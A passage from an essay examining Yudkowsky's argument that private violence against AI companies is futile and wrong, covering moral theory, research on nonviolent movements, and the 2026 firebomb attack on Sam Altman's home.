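Yudkowsky contrasts stopping AI research with causes in which a small success helps. If campaigners stop one coal plant, the planet ends up slightly cooler. If somebody stopped 5 percent of AI research, he says, everyone would still die, just a little later. The delay would be less than 5 percent, because the speed of research isn't proportional to the number of researchers.

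He also compares a desperate person to the parent of a child with cancer, who can't cure the child by killing puppies, however certain the diagnosis. A commenter thought the comparison would not persuade anyone tempted by violence, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas an AI executive does contribute to the danger. The commenter suggested a parent who attacks cigarette smokers instead. That is a better analogy, since smoking causes cancer, but attacking smokers wouldn't cure the child either.

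This also answers Solana. Yudkowsky asks critics whether they would conclude that AI had been stopped forever if they read of his arrest for attacking an AI company's headquarters. Nobody would, so critics can't infer what he believes from the fact that he hasn't attacked one. People in 1945 feared that the spread of nuclear weapons would kill their families, but they didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove it.

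Yudkowsky's argument relies on two conditions that critics also apply to the airstrike. Defensive force must be necessary, and it must have a reasonable prospect of success. If a driver's recklessness had sent a truck with no brakes rolling toward a crowd, many people would allow someone to shoot him if that would stop the truck. On Yudkowsky's account, an attack on an AI executive is like shooting the driver when the truck would roll on regardless, which would only add a death.

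Some philosophers doubt that defensive force always needs a prospect of success. A prisoner in a death camp may surely strike a guard, even if it won't save him. But the prisoner has no other recourse, and he strikes only the guard. A person who fears AI can still vote, campaign and persuade others, and an attack on a house or an office endangers people who have done nothing wrong.

The first premise can therefore be true while the conclusion is false. A private person in the allied states' position would be allowed to do whatever they may do, but no private person is ever in that position, because none can enforce a rule on every data center in the world. So Yudkowsky doesn't have to claim that soldiers have special moral standing.

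The same test also restricts governments. If the United States bombed one laboratory while the rest of the world went on training AI systems, it would accomplish as little as the lone attacker and have no better excuse. Yudkowsky says the airstrike in the op-ed was meant to protect a ban already working everywhere else. If the critics who expect widespread cheating are right, even the alliance's airstrikes would fail the test.

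### If the facts were different

Critics noticed that this argument depends on how the AI industry happens to work. A commenter on the 2026 essay reported that some people had asked in response whether terrorism would be worthwhile if it could stop AI. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky denied having said that and linked to his older essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)." In it he argues that humans who do something terrible for the common good often turn out to have been serving themselves, or to have misjudged the good it would do. He concludes that someone who finds himself reasoning toward such an act should distrust the reasoning and keep to the rule against it.

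That reason would still hold if the market for chips changed. But it also applies to presidents and generals, whose minds are no different. The best reply is that a lone attacker has to convince only himself, while an alliance needs the agreement of many people who can catch one another's mistakes.

A rights-based libertarian can reply more simply that killing an executive or a security guard is wrong because each has a right not to be killed. If the killing can't avert the disaster, the catastrophe exception doesn't apply and the right holds in full. The killing is therefore wrong because it violates that right, and its ineffectiveness only rules out the exception. This distinction matters because a long argument that terrorism doesn't work can sound as if its author has no other objection to terrorism.

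The commenter who reported the exchange was uneasy about that. Most people expect to hear simply that terrorism is evil, and get nervous when someone offers a complicated argument instead. Others in AI safety did call the attack evil, for the same reasons murder usually is. The commenter thought, without being fully confident, that there might be a deeper justification for the ordinary rule against violence, since people most need to be able to trust one another when the world is in danger.

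Others asked what people should do if governments refuse to act. One commenter pointed out that technology companies have enormous resources for blocking laws, and asked which moral principle makes private violence always wrong. A reply addressed only effectiveness, arguing that because governments treat AI as a military priority, a violent campaign would have to defeat the American and Chinese armed forces, which is much harder than winning a vote. The commenter who had cited Parliament's war against Charles I said that sane people with no other recourse should not be expected to hold back from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone.

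Locke would have asked whether people who turn to private violence to stop AI have no other recourse. He thought a man may kill a robber who attacks him on the road, because the law can't arrive in time and can't restore a lost life. The man may not hunt the robber down afterwards, because by then he can go to a judge. Extinction is like the man's death in that no court could repair it, but the danger has been public for years. People have had time to ask for laws, and they had that recourse even if they didn't get the laws they wanted.

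The hardest case for Yudkowsky would come after his treaty succeeded. If all data centers but one were supervised, no one could replace the owners of that one, and stopping them might save everyone. If the allies hesitated, his argument that private violence is futile would no longer rule it out. Nozick's theory offers another objection to private violence, because it allows people to stop anyone who uses an unreliable method to decide who deserves force. A private person could hardly know what was inside the data center, when even governments with large intelligence agencies were wrong about Iraq's weapons. But a libertarian who accepts Huemer's view has to admit that someone who did know, and had no other way to prevent the disaster, would have the same permission as the alliance. That conclusion is much narrower than the one Solana's test requires, and it doesn't apply to anyone today.

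### Whether violence helps a movement

An attack that can't stop AI directly might still affect the chance of a treaty. One commenter, defending local laws and campaigns, objected that Yudkowsky was too quick to dismiss small delays, since closing a leading laboratory might give governments several more months to pass laws. Another replied that some local efforts help to build a worldwide coalition, but that political violence makes this harder.

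Suppose, for illustration, that humanity survives only if governments agree to a treaty, and that the chance of agreement is 10 percent. If an attack gained enough time to raise that chance by half a percentage point, but turned enough voters and officials against the cause to lower it by two points, the chance of survival would fall to 8.5 percent. Even someone who cared only about the result should then reject the attack. Much of the argument therefore depends on how the public responds to violence.

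Yudkowsky says, without naming a study, that statistics show nonviolent movements achieve their goals more often, especially in countries with functioning police. The best-known figures come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of them aimed at overthrowing a government or ending an occupation. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and the violent ones 26 percent. These were mass movements, though, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether an attack by one person would succeed.

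Commenters argued about the claim at length. One pointed to the American revolutionaries and the founders of the Soviet Union, who fought and won. He also mentioned the Weathermen, an American group that planted bombs around 1970, some of whose members later held good university jobs. He suspected the record is misleading, because violent movements that win can justify or conceal what they did, and every government has a reason to tell its opponents that violence fails.

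Others replied that the careers of former Weathermen don't show that the group achieved its aims, and that neither eighteenth-century America nor Russia in 1917 had the kind of police Yudkowsky meant. The first commenter himself then offered a better argument against violence, which was that a violent uprising gives power to the people who are best at violence, and they may want a very different world from the one its founders wanted.

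Another commenter had reviewed the research on protest a few months earlier. He was 90 percent confident that peaceful protests work and 80 percent confident that violent ones don't, and he gave a 40 percent chance that violent protests harm their own cause. He thought the attack on Altman's house had more in common with a violent protest than with an uprising. His evidence included a 2021 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, and he wasn't sure how well such experiments predict real events.

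Readers challenged his confidence. One was surprised that he could be so sure when his own review had found little good data. Another suspected that researchers are reluctant to publish papers concluding that violence works, and added that a successful violent group can frighten people out of calling it violent, so a study of how the public reacts to "violent" groups would miss it.

A third suggested that a movement might benefit from a violent fringe as long as its official leaders disowned it. The reviewer knew of no good direct evidence on mixed movements, but guessed that an entirely peaceful one would do best. One commenter noted that many Americans sympathized with the man accused of killing the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in 2024. But winning public sympathy over insurance is very different from securing a treaty between the United States and China, which would require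 both governments to trust the people proposing it.

Yudkowsky also cites his opponents' behavior as evidence. Some supporters of faster AI development had been taunting people who fear extinction for not resorting to violence. He argues that they wouldn't do this if they thought violence would slow AI down, so they must expect it to help their own side. But a few online taunts are a poor measure of public opinion, and a commenter pointed out that one of the posts Yudkowsky quoted was a joke making his own point.

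### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting a gate on fire. According to the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos in *Criminal Complaint* (2026), the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters at about five that morning, struck the glass doors with a chair, and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that nobody was hurt at either place.

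State prosecutors charged the accused, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). They say he tried to kill a security guard as well as Altman. Federal prosecutors announced explosives and firearms charges in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), and said they would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy. He is presumed innocent. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, and new details about his mental health emerged in court, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

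According to the charging documents, police found the accused carrying a three-part document that opposed AI and the executives who build it. One part discussed "our impending extinction," and another urged people to kill the heads of AI companies. Villalobos quotes him as writing that if he was going to call on others to commit crimes, he had to "lead by example" and show that he was sincere. Solana had applied a similar test three years earlier, when he took violence as proof of belief. There is no sign that the accused had read Solana, but if the document is his, he was trying to prove his sincerity. The passages prosecutors have made public don't explain how killing one executive would stop the other companies.

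Groups that want to halt or slow AI condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI," according to Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026). PauseAI, which campaigns for a lawful pause, said that the accused had no role in the organization. He had joined its forum on the chat service Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, although the group had flagged one as ambiguous. PauseAI had to use its public statement to explain the chat history of someone it barely knew, which is roughly the kind of damage Yudkowsky meant when he wrote that the attack hurt the movement.

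Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* (2026) reported that Altman posted a photograph of his family and wrote that fear about AI "is justified," but that people should calm both their rhetoric and their tactics. Yudkowsky accepts only part of that advice. He thinks the leaders of a movement must ask their followers to be peaceful, but he refuses to stop predicting extinction, even though an unstable person might react badly, because people most need to be able to discuss dangers that large.

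Solana's warning that someone might get killed looks more reasonable after the attack than it did in 2023. But it gives no reason to think the prediction that everyone will die is false, and anyone who warns the public about a deadly danger runs some risk that a listener will respond with violence. The person giving the warning can make clear which responses would help and which would not. Proposing a treaty in an op-ed, and specifying who would enforce it, does that better than only predicting that everyone will die.
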